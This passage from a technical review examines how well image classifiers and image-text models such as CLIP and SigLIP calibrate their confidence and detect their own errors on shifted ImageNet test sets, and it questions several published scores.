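On ordinary ImageNet images, all 13 models score between 67% and 76%. On ImageNet-R, only Swin-L scores above zero. ViT-L/16 scores −34% there, so a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one in only a third of pairs, even though the model's ECE is 3.1%. Letting ViT-L/16 abstain on its least confident ImageNet-R images would lower its accuracy on the rest. On ImageNet-A, 11 of the 13 models score above zero, and the scores range from −11% to 92%.

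Pinto and colleagues concluded that researchers should test failure detection as well as calibration. They took the negative scores on ImageNet-R as evidence that several models were severely overconfident there, a problem that a low ECE had hidden.

### A check on the ImageNet-R scores

A perfectly calibrated model can't have a negative PRR, because its more confident predictions are always more likely to be right. A small calibration error leaves little room for a negative PRR. The calculation below is this report's own and uses only the accuracy and ECE published by Pinto and colleagues.

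Write $C$ for the confidence of an answer, $Y$ for its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and $A$ for the model's accuracy. The average confidence of right answers minus that of wrong answers is

$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid Y=1] - \mathbb{E}[C \mid Y=0] = \frac{\text{Cov}(C, Y)}{A(1-A)}$$

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when confidence and correctness rise together. For a perfectly calibrated model, the covariance equals the variance of the confidence, which can't be negative. Calibration errors can reduce it, but by no more than the ECE, because no confidence is more than 1 away from the average:

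$$\text{Cov}(C, Y) \ge \text{Var}(C) - \text{ECE}$$

Wrong answers can therefore be more confident on average than right ones only if the variance of the confidence is smaller than the ECE. For ViT-L/16 on ImageNet-R, the ECE is 0.0307, so the standard deviation of its confidence would have to be below about 0.175. Confidences spread evenly between 31% and 91% have roughly that standard deviation. A classifier that gets 62% of images this varied right would normally give many answers with confidence above 91% and many with confidence below 31%.

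Pinto and colleagues published histograms of ViT-L/16's confidence in its right and wrong answers for ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. They describe the network as often more confident in the wrong ones, but give no averages or standard deviations to compare with this limit.

PRR depends on the order of the answers and not on their average confidence, so this first result does not settle the matter. The same argument works for order if each confidence is replaced by its percentile rank $R$, from 0 for the least confident answer to 1 for the most confident. No rank is more than one half away from the average rank, which halves the damage that calibration errors can do. The covariance between rank and confidence can't be negative, so

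$$\text{PRR} = \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(R, Y)}{A(1-A)} \ge -\frac{\text{ECE}}{A(1-A)}$$

For ViT-L/16, the lower limit is −0.0307 / (0.615 × 0.385), or about −13%. The reported score of −34% is far below it.

| Model | Lowest PRR its ECE allows on ImageNet-R | Reported PRR |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | −11 | −40 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | −13 | −19 |
| ViT-B/16 | −21 | −46 |
| ViT-L/16 | −13 | −34 |
| Swin-B | −9 | −33 |

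ConvNeXt-L is also below its limit, but the six BiT models are not, because their ECEs of 12% to 16% are high enough to allow a negative PRR.

Binning seems unlikely to explain the conflict, although a binned ECE can understate the true error. If the wrong answers in a bin all had slightly higher confidence than the right ones, the bin's average would not show it. Pinto and colleagues also computed the error with bins that each hold the same number of predictions, and again got 3.07% for ViT-L/16. With 15 such bins, the usual number, the worst possible ordering inside every bin would lower the limit only from −13% to about −20%.

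The team's appendix gives a second reason for doubt. The researchers repeated the tests with the image preparation recommended for each model. For transformers, accuracy and ECE on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R moved by less than one point, but PRR changed a great deal. The table gives each score with standard and then with recommended preparation.

| Model | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
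|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 63.9, 64.6 | 11.5, 49.5 | −46.0, −33.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | 69.8, 69.7 | −10.7, 5.9 | −34.1, −31.1 |
| Swin-B | 64.2, 64.0 | 32.7, 17.1 | −33.0, −16.7 |
| Swin-L | 63.5, 63.8 | 56.5, −10.8 | 36.5, −25.4 |

With the recommended preparation, all 13 models score below zero on ImageNet-R. Swin-L, previously the only model above zero, drops by 62 points. ImageNet-R is far too large for chance to produce a drop of that size.

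The scores are stable on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, which use all 1,000 classes, but unstable on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which use 200. This suggests an error in computing PRR on the 200-class sets, although the published tables can't show what it was. Such an error would also explain why BiT-R152x4 scores 92% on ImageNet-A, far above any model's score on ordinary images. The ImageNet-A scores are therefore doubtful too, even where they are positive. The models and both test sets are public, so other researchers could easily recompute the scores.

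The results on ImageNet-Sketch show no sign of this problem, and ImageNet-R also includes sketches. Every model scores between 59% and 70% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the models rank their answers much better than chance on drawings, though less well than on photographs. The results also support the principle that a better-calibrated model is not always better at detecting its failures. ViT-L/16 has a higher ECE than Swin-B on ImageNet-Sketch (10.7% against 7.8%) but separates its right and wrong answers better.

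### Other tests under distribution shift

Other researchers have found that confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones under distribution shift, though less well than on ordinary images. For example, Orhan's largest Instagram-pretrained network had a far higher AURRA on ImageNet-A than a random ranking would give.

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) measures a classifier's error rate on the images it answers when it abstains on the rest, averaged over response rates up to a chosen limit. The table compares softmax confidence with the margin between the two highest raw scores for VOLO, an attention-based network, on ordinary ImageNet images and on a mixture of ordinary and shifted images. Figures are percentages, and lower is better.

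| Score | Ordinary: up to 10% | Ordinary: up to 100% | With shift: up to 10% | With shift: up to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1.31 | 3.72 | 1.33 | 9.59 |
| Raw-score margin | 0.31 | 3.44 | 0.46 | 9.72 |

If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the error rate would be the same at every response rate. With the shifted images included, VOLO's error rate averages 1.3% over response rates up to a tenth and 9.6% over all response rates, so its most confident answers are much more accurate than the rest. ConvNeXt shows the same pattern with the margin score, where the averages are 0.26% and 8.20%. This is further reason to doubt that ConvNeXt ranks its answers backwards on ImageNet-R, although these figures come from a mixture of images, not ImageNet-R alone.

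VOLO's most confident answers also include about a third as many mistakes when they are selected by the margin instead of softmax confidence. Both measures come from the same network and the same answers, so some confident mistakes result from how softmax turns raw scores into a probability. The difference disappears when the network answers for every image.

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) reports a similar result for a confidence score that divides the highest logit by the norm of all the logits. This score ranked answers better than softmax confidence did on ImageNet, with similar gains on ImageNet-V2. Under several distribution shifts, it also let a ResNet-50 answer more images while matching its accuracy on unshifted images.

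Temperature scaling does less for failure detection under shift. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tests it on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose test samples come from a different hospital than the training samples. Temperature scaling greatly reduced ECE but did not bring the network closer to the ideal ranking, in which it would abstain on its mistakes first. Ensembles and a training method that gradually softens the labels improved both ECE and the ranking. In another experiment, on artificial two-class data, the network's ranking moved further from the ideal as the shift became stronger.

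Two further papers use these test sets, but mostly for other kinds of models. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) measures AUROC on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R for SigLIP, an image-text model. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) compares ways of scoring the answers of CLIP and EVA on test sets that include ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, and finds that scores based on likelihood ratios give the best trade-off between errors and abstentions. Neither paper repeats the PRR measurements for ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin models fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the doubtful scores still need a direct check.

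### Evidence from 523 classifiers on ordinary images

In the largest study of failure detection, Galil and colleagues measured AUROC, ECE and several related quantities for 523 released classifiers on ImageNet. Their results show that calibration and failure detection are loosely connected, but the study covers only ordinary images, so it can't show how the models behave on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R.

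On ordinary images, Galil and colleagues report an AUROC of 88.5% for ViT-L/16 fine-tuned on 384-pixel images. Pinto and colleagues report a PRR of 76.9% for a model of the same name, which converts to an AUROC of 88.4%. This close agreement also supports the reading of PRR given above.

Across all 523 models, a higher AUROC tended to go with a lower ECE, but the rank correlation was only −0.44, and its sign differed between model families. Among 33 ResNets, it was −0.74, so the better calibrated networks also tended to separate their mistakes from their correct predictions better. Among 28 networks of a transformer family called XCiT, it was +0.76, so a user who picked an XCiT model for its low ECE would tend to get one whose confidence scores were worse at identifying its errors.

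The study also found that EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, makes mistakes even among its most confident answers, so it can't reach 95% accuracy however few images it answers. ViT-B/32, trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, is less accurate overall but stays above 95% whenever it answers fewer than half the images. The best ViT reaches 99% accuracy on the 47% of images where it is most confident.

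Some ViTs outperformed every other architecture on every measure, but others trained with similar data and strong augmentation did not. Galil and colleagues could not identify what made the difference. More data and a design meant for reliable uncertainty did not guarantee better results. The largest Plex model, which Tran and colleagues pretrained on about 4 billion images, had an AUROC of 87.7%. Eighteen ViTs pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet-21K scored higher.

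Knowledge distillation, in which a network learns from the outputs of another network, improved AUROC and ECE more than any other training method in the comparison. The students often did better than their teachers on both measures. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped less consistently. The PRR scores of Pinto and colleagues on ordinary images suggest a modest benefit, with pretraining raising PRR from 70.5% to 73.4% for ConvNeXt-B and from 68.2% to 72.0% for Swin-B.

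Galil and colleagues also found that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC on ordinary images. Temperature scaling leaves the predicted classes unchanged, but it can change how the images rank by confidence, because the size of the correction depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. The models that benefited most tended to be underconfident ones, with a fitted temperature below 1, while those with a temperature above 1 more often got worse.

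This result fits poorly with the one from Camelyon17, where temperature scaling did not close the gap to the ideal ranking. Camelyon17 has only two classes, so all the probability not given to the predicted class goes to the other one, and temperature scaling can't change how the images rank by confidence. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R have 200 classes, so temperature scaling could reorder the images there, but whether that would improve or worsen the ranking is an open question.

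### The mistakes that remain on ImageNet-A

How much a confident mistake matters depends partly on its type. Mistaking one beetle for another is less serious than mistaking an alligator for a cliff. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) built a program that sorts mistakes by type and ran it on 962 models. They used the full program on ImageNet and a partial version on ImageNet-A.

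The program checks for the mildest explanation first. It counts an answer as correct if the predicted class includes the true one. It calls a mistake fine-grained if both classes belong to the same group of similar classes, using 161 groups that the team defined. A mistake is also mild if the photograph shows something outside ImageNet's classes, such as an unlisted fish species, and the model picks the nearest class. The program attributes a mistake to spurious correlation if the model names an object that often appears alongside the true one but is absent from the picture, such as skis in a photograph of a ski mask. It classifies all other mistakes as model failures, the most serious type.

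On ImageNet-A, much less of the error has a mild explanation than on ImageNet:

| Type of mistake | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained, share of mistakes on living things | up to 88% | up to 47% |
| Spurious correlation, share of mistakes on artefacts | up to 15% | up to 6.2% |
| Overlapping classes, share of all mistakes | up to 8.5% | below 0.8% |

Overlap is rare partly because Hendrycks and colleagues left out classes that are easy to confuse. Even for the best models, the program could explain only about half of the mistakes on ImageNet-A. The unexplained share shrinks as accuracy rises, so more accurate models make fewer and milder mistakes.

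The true share of serious failures is probably somewhat lower. The program can recognise untypical examples on ImageNet, where they were rare, but its ImageNet-A version had no list of them. It also tends to leave mistakes unexplained when it is unsure. Among one large ViT's ImageNet mistakes, it left unexplained 62 of the 378 that a panel of experts had explained.

Hendrycks and colleagues viewed tens of thousands of candidate images and described such failures in networks from 2019. The networks applied some concepts too broadly, labeling tricycles as bicycles and digital clocks as keyboards or calculators. They also relied on backgrounds, associating snow with shovels and wood with nails. The predicted label for a swimming alligator changed between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel from one frame to the next.

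ImageNet-A can include unconfident mistakes as well as confident ones, although people sometimes describe it as a collection of confident mistakes. Its filter capped the probability of the true class but set no minimum for the wrong one, so a network could give its wrong answer a probability of 99% or 20%. Some of the errors may also be forgivable, since Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students got about 90% of the images right.

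Peychev and colleagues sorted the mistakes without regard to confidence, so their results don't show whether the serious failures are also the confident ones. A classifier that mistook a lynx for a Persian cat with 95% confidence and an alligator for a cliff with 30% confidence would be far safer than one with the confidences reversed, though both would have the same accuracy and could have the same ECE.

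## Whether zero-shot image-text models give trustworthy confidence

Unlike most of the classifiers discussed so far, zero-shot image-text models such as CLIP do not learn their probabilities from ImageNet's labels. They compare an image with the names of the classes, so any match between their confidence and accuracy on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R must come from what they learned on captioned web images. In 2021 Minderer and colleagues found that CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy. Later studies of many more models found that some CLIP models are badly miscalibrated, but that a single temperature fitted on ImageNet corrects most of the error, even on hard images where the same correction worsens the calibration of some supervised models.

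### How CLIP arrives at its confidence

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and one that does the same for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both together on WIT, their own collection of 400 million captioned web images. At each step, they trained the networks to match 32,768 images with their captions. This method, called contrastive training, raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers the similarity of all mismatched pairs. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings.

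Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, and they differ very little for plausible class names. CLIP therefore multiplies every similarity by a learned scale before softmax. The scale started at about 14, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable.

To classify an image, one puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" and computes its embedding. With $\mathbf{u}$ for the image's embedding, $\mathbf{t}_k$ for that of class $k$ and $s$ for the scale,

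$$p^{(k)} = \frac{\exp(s \cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{t}_k))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(s \cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{t}_j))}$$

Suppose an image has similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22 to three class names. At a scale of 100, the scores are 28, 25 and 22, and the top answer gets 95%. At a scale of 50, they are 14, 12.5 and 11, and the same answer gets 79%. Halving the scale is the same as temperature scaling with $T = 2$, so CLIP has a built-in temperature, which it learned while matching images to captions.

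Without the scale, the similarities are almost useless as probabilities. The three in the example would give the top answer 34%, compared with 33% for a blind guess. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, plotted confidence computed from CLIP's raw similarities on several datasets and found it close to uniform over the classes. They therefore describe CLIP as systematically underconfident, but this applies only to CLIP without its learned scale, and people normally use CLIP with it.

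The probabilities also depend on which class names are on the list. If the three-class example had 100 more classes, each with a similarity of 0.22, the top answer's confidence at a scale of 100 would fall from 95% to 77% for the same image. A supervised ImageNet classifier is trained to fit its probabilities over 1,000 fixed classes to ImageNet's labels, whereas CLIP's training never involves a fixed list.

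CLIP's training gives some reason to expect good calibration when it matches captions to images, but not necessarily when it classifies images. Guo and colleagues traced overconfidence to networks that get nearly every training image right and then keep reducing their loss by becoming more certain. Radford and colleagues did not regard overfitting as a major concern for CLIP because its dataset was so large, so its probabilities should be roughly right for matching captions. But in training CLIP picks one caption out of 32,768 random ones, while in classification it picks one name out of 200 or 1,000, some of them closely related, and nothing in the training adjusts the scale to classification.

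### Calibration depends on the training data

*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) tested whether the 2021 finding holds for CLIP models in general. It compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models and 32 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet with 127 ImageNet classifiers that had no image-text training. The CLIP models had ResNet, ConvNeXt or ViT image encoders. Some were trained on WIT and others on 80 million to 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION, the open collection behind many OpenCLIP models. The study measured ECE and negative log-likelihood on ordinary ImageNet images and six shifted test sets, including ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

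CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated than other models. Models trained on WIT and LAION formed separate clusters in the plots, and models trained on different subsets of LAION could have similar accuracy but quite different calibration. Those trained on the smallest subset, of 80 million pairs, were much worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Tu and colleagues said their results conflicted with those of Minderer and colleagues because the 2021 study had mainly used CLIP models trained on WIT.

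*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) later extended the comparison to 84 zero-shot and 44 fine-tuned CLIP models and published exact figures for some of them. The accuracies in this table are averages over ImageNet and six shifted sets, and the ECEs appear to be too. All figures are percentages.

| Image encoder | Training data | Accuracy | ECE as released | ECE after temperature scaling |
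|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | WIT, 400 million pairs | 59 | 5 | 6 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 61 | 13 | 5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 64 | 13 | 5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | LAION, 2 billion | 64 | 12 | 5 |
| ViT-L/14 | WIT, 400 million | 72 | 6 | 5 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 68 | 17 | 6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 72 | 11 | 4 |
| ViT-L/14 | CommonPool-XL | 72 | 3 | 4 |

WIT and the smaller LAION set each have about 400 million pairs, so the ViT-B/16 models trained on them differ mainly in the choice of pairs. The raw ECE is 5% for the WIT model and 13% for the LAION model, and the gap is 11 points for the larger encoder, ViT-L/14. Dataset size has a less consistent effect. Training on five times as much LAION data lowered the raw ECE of ViT-L/14 by 6 points but did not change that of ViT-B/16.

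The source of the images also does not fully explain differences in calibration. CommonPool and LAION both come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two ViT-L/14 models, one trained on each dataset, have the same accuracy, but one has a raw ECE of 3% and the other 11%. The difference could come from how the curators chose the image-text pairs or from training settings such as batch size, but the study did not separate these.

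Training on cleaner data doesn't reliably improve calibration. The follow-up includes models trained on pairs that a filtering network or curation procedure selected for quality. These models were usually more accurate, but no better calibrated after temperature scaling. MetaCLIP's ViT-B/16, trained on 400 million curated pairs, was 6 points more accurate than the one trained on 400 million LAION pairs, but its ECE after scaling was 8%, compared with 5% for the LAION model.

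Vishniakov and colleagues found that their base-sized CLIP models were overconfident on ImageNet-R. The training data may also explain this result, since those models were trained on 400 million image-text pairs from LAION. If they had used OpenAI's models, they might not have concluded that supervised models are better calibrated than CLIP models.

The wording of the sentence around the class name affects calibration less than the training data does. Radford and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 80 different sentences for each class, which raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 3.5 points over a single sentence. For the ViT-B/16 trained on WIT, Tu and colleagues found a raw ECE of 5% with either one sentence or 80, and between 5% and 7% with sentences written by language models. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 6% in every case.

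### How well one temperature transfers

Temperature scaling removes most of the calibration differences in the table. It narrows the ECE range of the four ViT-L/14 models from 3–17% to 4–6%. The three models that were already well calibrated change by only one percentage point, two of them for the worse, while the badly calibrated models become about as well calibrated as the rest. So a training set that hurts CLIP's calibration seems mostly to leave its logits at the wrong scale, which a single temperature can correct.

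Tu and colleagues fitted each model's temperature on half of the ImageNet validation images and did not refit it on shifted images. After temperature scaling, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy, including fine-tuned CLIP models. This held on both ordinary and shifted images, whether measured by ECE or negative log-likelihood. On ImageNet-A, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of the CLIP models but did not clearly improve the other models. Ovadia and colleagues had found in 2019 that temperatures fitted on clean images lose their effect as images change, and CLIP was the first large exception.

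Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models*, compared 35 image-text models, including CLIP variants, SigLIP, BLIP and Flava, with ImageNet classifiers such as ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin. They tested the models on ordinary ImageNet images, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Before any correction, some ImageNet classifiers had a lower ECE than the image-text models. After temperature scaling, the average ECE dropped to 5% for the image-text models and rose to 15% for the ImageNet classifiers.

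The team then fitted the temperature under harder conditions. Fitting it on either CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, or the photographs in DomainNet reduced ECE on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Fitting it on broad categories such as "bag" and testing on narrow ones such as "backpack", or the reverse, was only slightly worse than using matching categories. ECE stopped improving after 40 to 50 labelled images, even on ImageNet, where 50 images can't cover more than 5% of the classes.

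Forty images are enough because temperature scaling estimates only one number. It is more surprising that a temperature fitted on CIFAR-10 also works. This suggests that the error in a CLIP model's scale is about the same across different sets of images and class names, so a user could fit the temperature on whatever labelled photographs they have.

Li and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that a temperature fitted on labelled source data often fails to transfer under distribution shift, so they propose a method that needs no labels. It sets CLIP's temperature on the new images so that CLIP's probabilities agree as closely as possible with those of a second, supervised classifier. They used the two models together to estimate the supervised classifier's error rate on sets such as ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-C, and their estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 6.7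 for the best earlier method. This experiment tests how well the method predicts accuracy and does not compare their temperature with one fitted on ImageNet, so it does not contradict the results of Tu and colleagues.

A more serious worry is that CLIP's training images may include some of the test images, or near copies of them, because ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R both come from the web. Tu and colleagues think such overlap is unlikely to have affected their conclusions, partly because earlier checks found only isolated effects on accuracy and partly because they compare models on the same test sets. The second argument is weak. Overlap would help models trained on billions of web images more than models trained on ImageNet, so it could distort this comparison. ObjectNet is safer because crowd workers took its photographs for the dataset. Tu and colleagues include it in their averages, but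 the published figures don't show it separately.

### Why the same correction helps CLIP and harms ConvNeXt

Hekler and colleagues also fitted temperatures on ImageNet, and this raised their ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet-A. The most likely reason for the difference is the direction of the correction.

Many CLIP models trained on LAION are overconfident, so their fitted temperature should be above 1, which lowers their confidence. If a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 10 points on ImageNet and 14 points on a harder set, lowering confidence by about 10 points on both leaves gaps of about 0 and 4, so calibration improves on both sets. ConvNeXt is underconfident on ImageNet, so its fitted temperature is below 1. This raises its confidence everywhere, including on hard images, where its underconfidence had been offsetting the drop in accuracy.

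This also explains why the ImageNet classifiers got worse on average in the 35-model study. Recent training recipes often include label smoothing and mixup, which lower confidence, so many of these classifiers are probably underconfident. Older ones, such as the ResNet-50 and the ViT that Hekler and colleagues tested, are overconfident, and temperature scaling helped them even on ImageNet-A. A mix of the two would show no clear trend, which is what Tu and colleagues saw on ImageNet-A.

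How much accuracy a model loses also matters. The largest CLIP model in the 2021 paper was about as accurate on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet, while the ConvNeXt-B that Pinto and colleagues tested lost 33 points. A model trained on ImageNet labels faces a shift when it is tested on other datasets, whereas ImageNet itself is unfamiliar to a zero-shot model. A temperature that suits a zero-shot model on ImageNet therefore has a better chance of suiting it on the other datasets. The success of the CIFAR-10 temperature fits this explanation.

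ConvNeXt's convolutional design has little effect on whether temperature scaling helps. In the table of CLIP models, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of the ConvNeXt-B trained on 2 billion LAION image-text pairs from 12% to 5%, almost exactly as it did for the ViT-B/16 trained on the same data. Temperature scaling improves the calibration of this kind of network after contrastive training on captions, but can worsen it after supervised training on ImageNet.

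This explanation remains an inference, because Tu and colleagues measured ECE and negative log-likelihood, neither of which shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. To confirm it, someone would need to publish the fitted temperature and the signed confidence gap for each model. If the explanation is right, a user can tell in advance whether to trust a temperature on harder images. A temperature above 1 is fairly safe because it lowers confidence, as the shift requires, while a temperature below 1 is a warning sign because it raises confidence.

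### Fine-tuning on ImageNet

Developers often fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet to gain accuracy. In their follow-up study, Tu and colleagues reported that fine-tuning increased both accuracy and calibration error on all test sets, and they repeated this in their summary of findings. In their first study, they had written that fine-tuned CLIP models tend to have "higher classification accuracy and lower calibration error". The word "lower" is almost certainly a slip, because they called this result a trade-off.

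In both studies, however, a few fine-tuned models were better calibrated than their zero-shot versions before temperature scaling. This is unsurprising if the fine-tuned models started from LAION-trained ones, whose raw ECE could be 13% or more. After temperature scaling, the zero-shot models were better calibrated. Fine-tuning on a larger, 12,000-class version of ImageNet before the standard one did not improve calibration, but it made the models better at detecting images from unfamiliar classes.

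Fine-tuning methods differ in how much of CLIP they change. In the follow-up, the team applied several of them to CLIP models trained on WIT.

| Method | What it trains | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|
| FLYP | the whole model, with CLIP's own contrastive loss | higher error, still overconfident after temperature scaling |
| LP-FT | the final classifier first, then the whole encoder | slightly higher error, which temperature scaling removes |
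| WiSE-FT | the whole encoder, then averages its weights with the original ones | slightly higher error, which temperature scaling removes |
| Tip-Adapter | a small add-on that stores labelled examples | stays well calibrated |
| CoOp, PromptSRC | learned prompts | stays well calibrated |

Methods that leave most of the original model unchanged, or return part of the way to it, keep its calibration best. FLYP, which fine-tunes contrastively, damages CLIP's calibration even though its training loss is the closest to CLIP's own. It mostly preserves CLIP's tendency to recognise objects by shape, where most classifiers rely on texture. For a ViT-B/32, the share of shape-based decisions was 0.58 before fine-tuning, 0.56 after contrastive fine-tuning and 0.40 after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet. Contrastive fine-tuning on about a million images with only 1,000 class names may allow the kind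 of overfitting that 400 million different captions prevented, but the team did not test this.

### Learned prompts and classes they have not seen

Prompt tuning changes CLIP the least. It replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few learned vectors and leaves both encoders unchanged. It learns the vectors from a few labelled images per class, often 16. CoOp learns vectors for the text encoder, and MaPLe learns them for both encoders.

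Prompt tuning does little harm to calibration on the classes used for tuning but can do a lot on others. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) tuned the prompts of a CLIP ViT-B/16 on half the classes in each of 11 datasets, then measured ECE separately on those "base" classes and on the remaining "novel" classes.

| Model | ImageNet, base | ImageNet, novel | Average of 11 datasets, base | Average of 11 datasets, novel |
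|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| CoOp | 1.7 | 10.7 | 6.4 | 12.5 |
| MaPLe | 2.3 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.8 |

Tuned models tended to be underconfident on base classes and overconfident on novel ones. This resolves an apparent conflict with Tu and colleagues, who found that CoOp stays well calibrated. On ImageNet classes seen in tuning, CoOp's calibration was only 0.1 points worse than zero-shot CLIP's. All 200 classes in each of ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are ImageNet classes, so for a prompt tuned on all of ImageNet, these datasets contain new kinds of images but no new class names. Calibration is a bigger problem for someone who tunes a prompt on one set of products and later adds others to the list.

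Sharifdeen and colleagues proposed two additions to the training loss. One acts on the margin, the amount by which the true class's score exceeds the highest wrong score. With $m_i$ for the margin on image $i$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\alpha \cdot \text{mean}(m_i) + \beta \cdot \text{Var}(m_i)$$

This rewards large margins, against underconfidence, and even ones, against sudden spikes of confidence. The other addition keeps the class-name embeddings distributed as they were in the original CLIP, by penalising changes in their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

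$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mom}} = \lVert \mu_{\text{tuned}} - \mu_{\text{CLIP}} \rVert^2 + \lVert \Sigma_{\text{tuned}} - \Sigma_{\text{CLIP}} \rVert_F^2$$

On novel classes, MaPLe's average ECE over the 11 datasets fell from 5.8% to 4.2%, and the embedding penalty seems to account for all of the improvement. In a test of the separate parts on ten of the datasets, the margin term alone had a mean ECE of 6.15%, the same as plain MaPLe, and adding the embedding penalty lowered it to 4.48%. The paper gives an average of 5.09% for the margin term alone, but this doesn't match the ten figures printed beside it, from which the 6.15% is calculated. The corrected mean fits better with the paper's warning that the margin term by itself can worsen overconfidence on novel classes, because it also widens the gap when the top answer is wrong.

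The paper's supplement has results for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, again with MaPLe. ZS-Norm and Penalty are earlier methods meant to keep the tuned model's scores in the range that zero-shot CLIP produces. Figures are percentages.

| Method | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-A ECE | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-R ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaPLe | 68.3 | 2.5 | 85.2 | 3.1 |
| MaPLe with ZS-Norm | 68.4 | 7.0 | 85.2 | 7.1 |
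| MaPLe with Penalty | 68.6 | 7.5 | 85.2 | 7.3 |
| MaPLe with the new losses | 67.9 | 2.2 | 85.3 | 2.1 |

These calibration errors are low for such hard images. For comparison, the best ImageNet-A result among Pinto and colleagues' 13 supervised models, with standard image preparation, was 6.2%. The gain from the new losses is clear on ImageNet-R but doubtful on ImageNet-A, where it is only 0.3 points, less than the half-point sampling error for accuracy on 7,500 images.

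The supplement has separate tables for base and novel classes, but the MaPLe rows for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are identical in both, to the second decimal. Two different halves of the classes are unlikely to produce the same accuracies and ECEs. The tables probably show one measurement twice, over all the classes or over one half, so they can't support the claim that the method works equally well on both halves under shift.

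Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the prompt for each test image. It has no label to learn from, so it usually makes the model's answers for several crops of the image more certain and more alike. This leads to overconfidence because it rewards certainty whether or not the answer is right. Two calibrated versions, C-TPT and O-TPT, counter this by keeping the embeddings of the class names spread out. C-TPT rewards their dispersion, while O-TPT pushes them towards right angles with one another. Sharifdeen and colleagues' embedding penalty is similar but acts during training, whereas the test-time methods need extra computation for every image.

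These methods all suggest that CLIP's calibration depends heavily on how its class-name embeddings are arranged. If tuning pushes two of these embeddings apart, CLIP becomes more confident on every image that resembles either class, whether or not its prediction is correct.

### SigLIP and other image-text models

SigLIP, a Google model, resembles CLIP but has a different training loss. CLIP's loss applies softmax over all the captions in a batch, while SigLIP's treats each image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question, so its probabilities never have to sum to one over a list. Applying softmax over class names therefore differs more from SigLIP's training than from CLIP's, and one might expect SigLIP to be worse calibrated as a result.

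The evidence is mildly reassuring. These are the follow-up study's figures for the larger models, in percent, with accuracy averaged over several test sets.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE as released | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72 | 6 | 5 |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 75 | 7 | 4 |
| BLIP-2 | 53 | 14 | 8 |
| ViTamin-L | 79 | 21 | 17 |

SigLIP's calibration is a point worse than CLIP's before temperature scaling and a point better afterwards. In their overview, Tu and colleagues describe SigLIP as weak on calibration, but in their detailed discussion they describe its calibration error as low. The figures support the second description, though they don't include SigLIP's calibration on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R alone.

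ViTamin, an image-text model with a hybrid encoder, is the most accurate model in the table and has by far the worst measured calibration, but this may be an evaluation error. Its ECE and error rate are both 21%, and a smaller ViTamin has an ECE of 37% and an error rate of 38%. ECE matches the error rate this closely when a model gives nearly 100% confidence to every answer. That would happen if the scores were multiplied by far too large a scale, for example because the evaluation code applied the learned scale twice. Fitting a temperature should then have corrected the problem, but an ECE of 17% remained, so the fitting may have failed too. Both ViTamin results need recomputing before anyone uses them as evidence that accurate image-text models can be severely overconfident.

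### Models that answer in words

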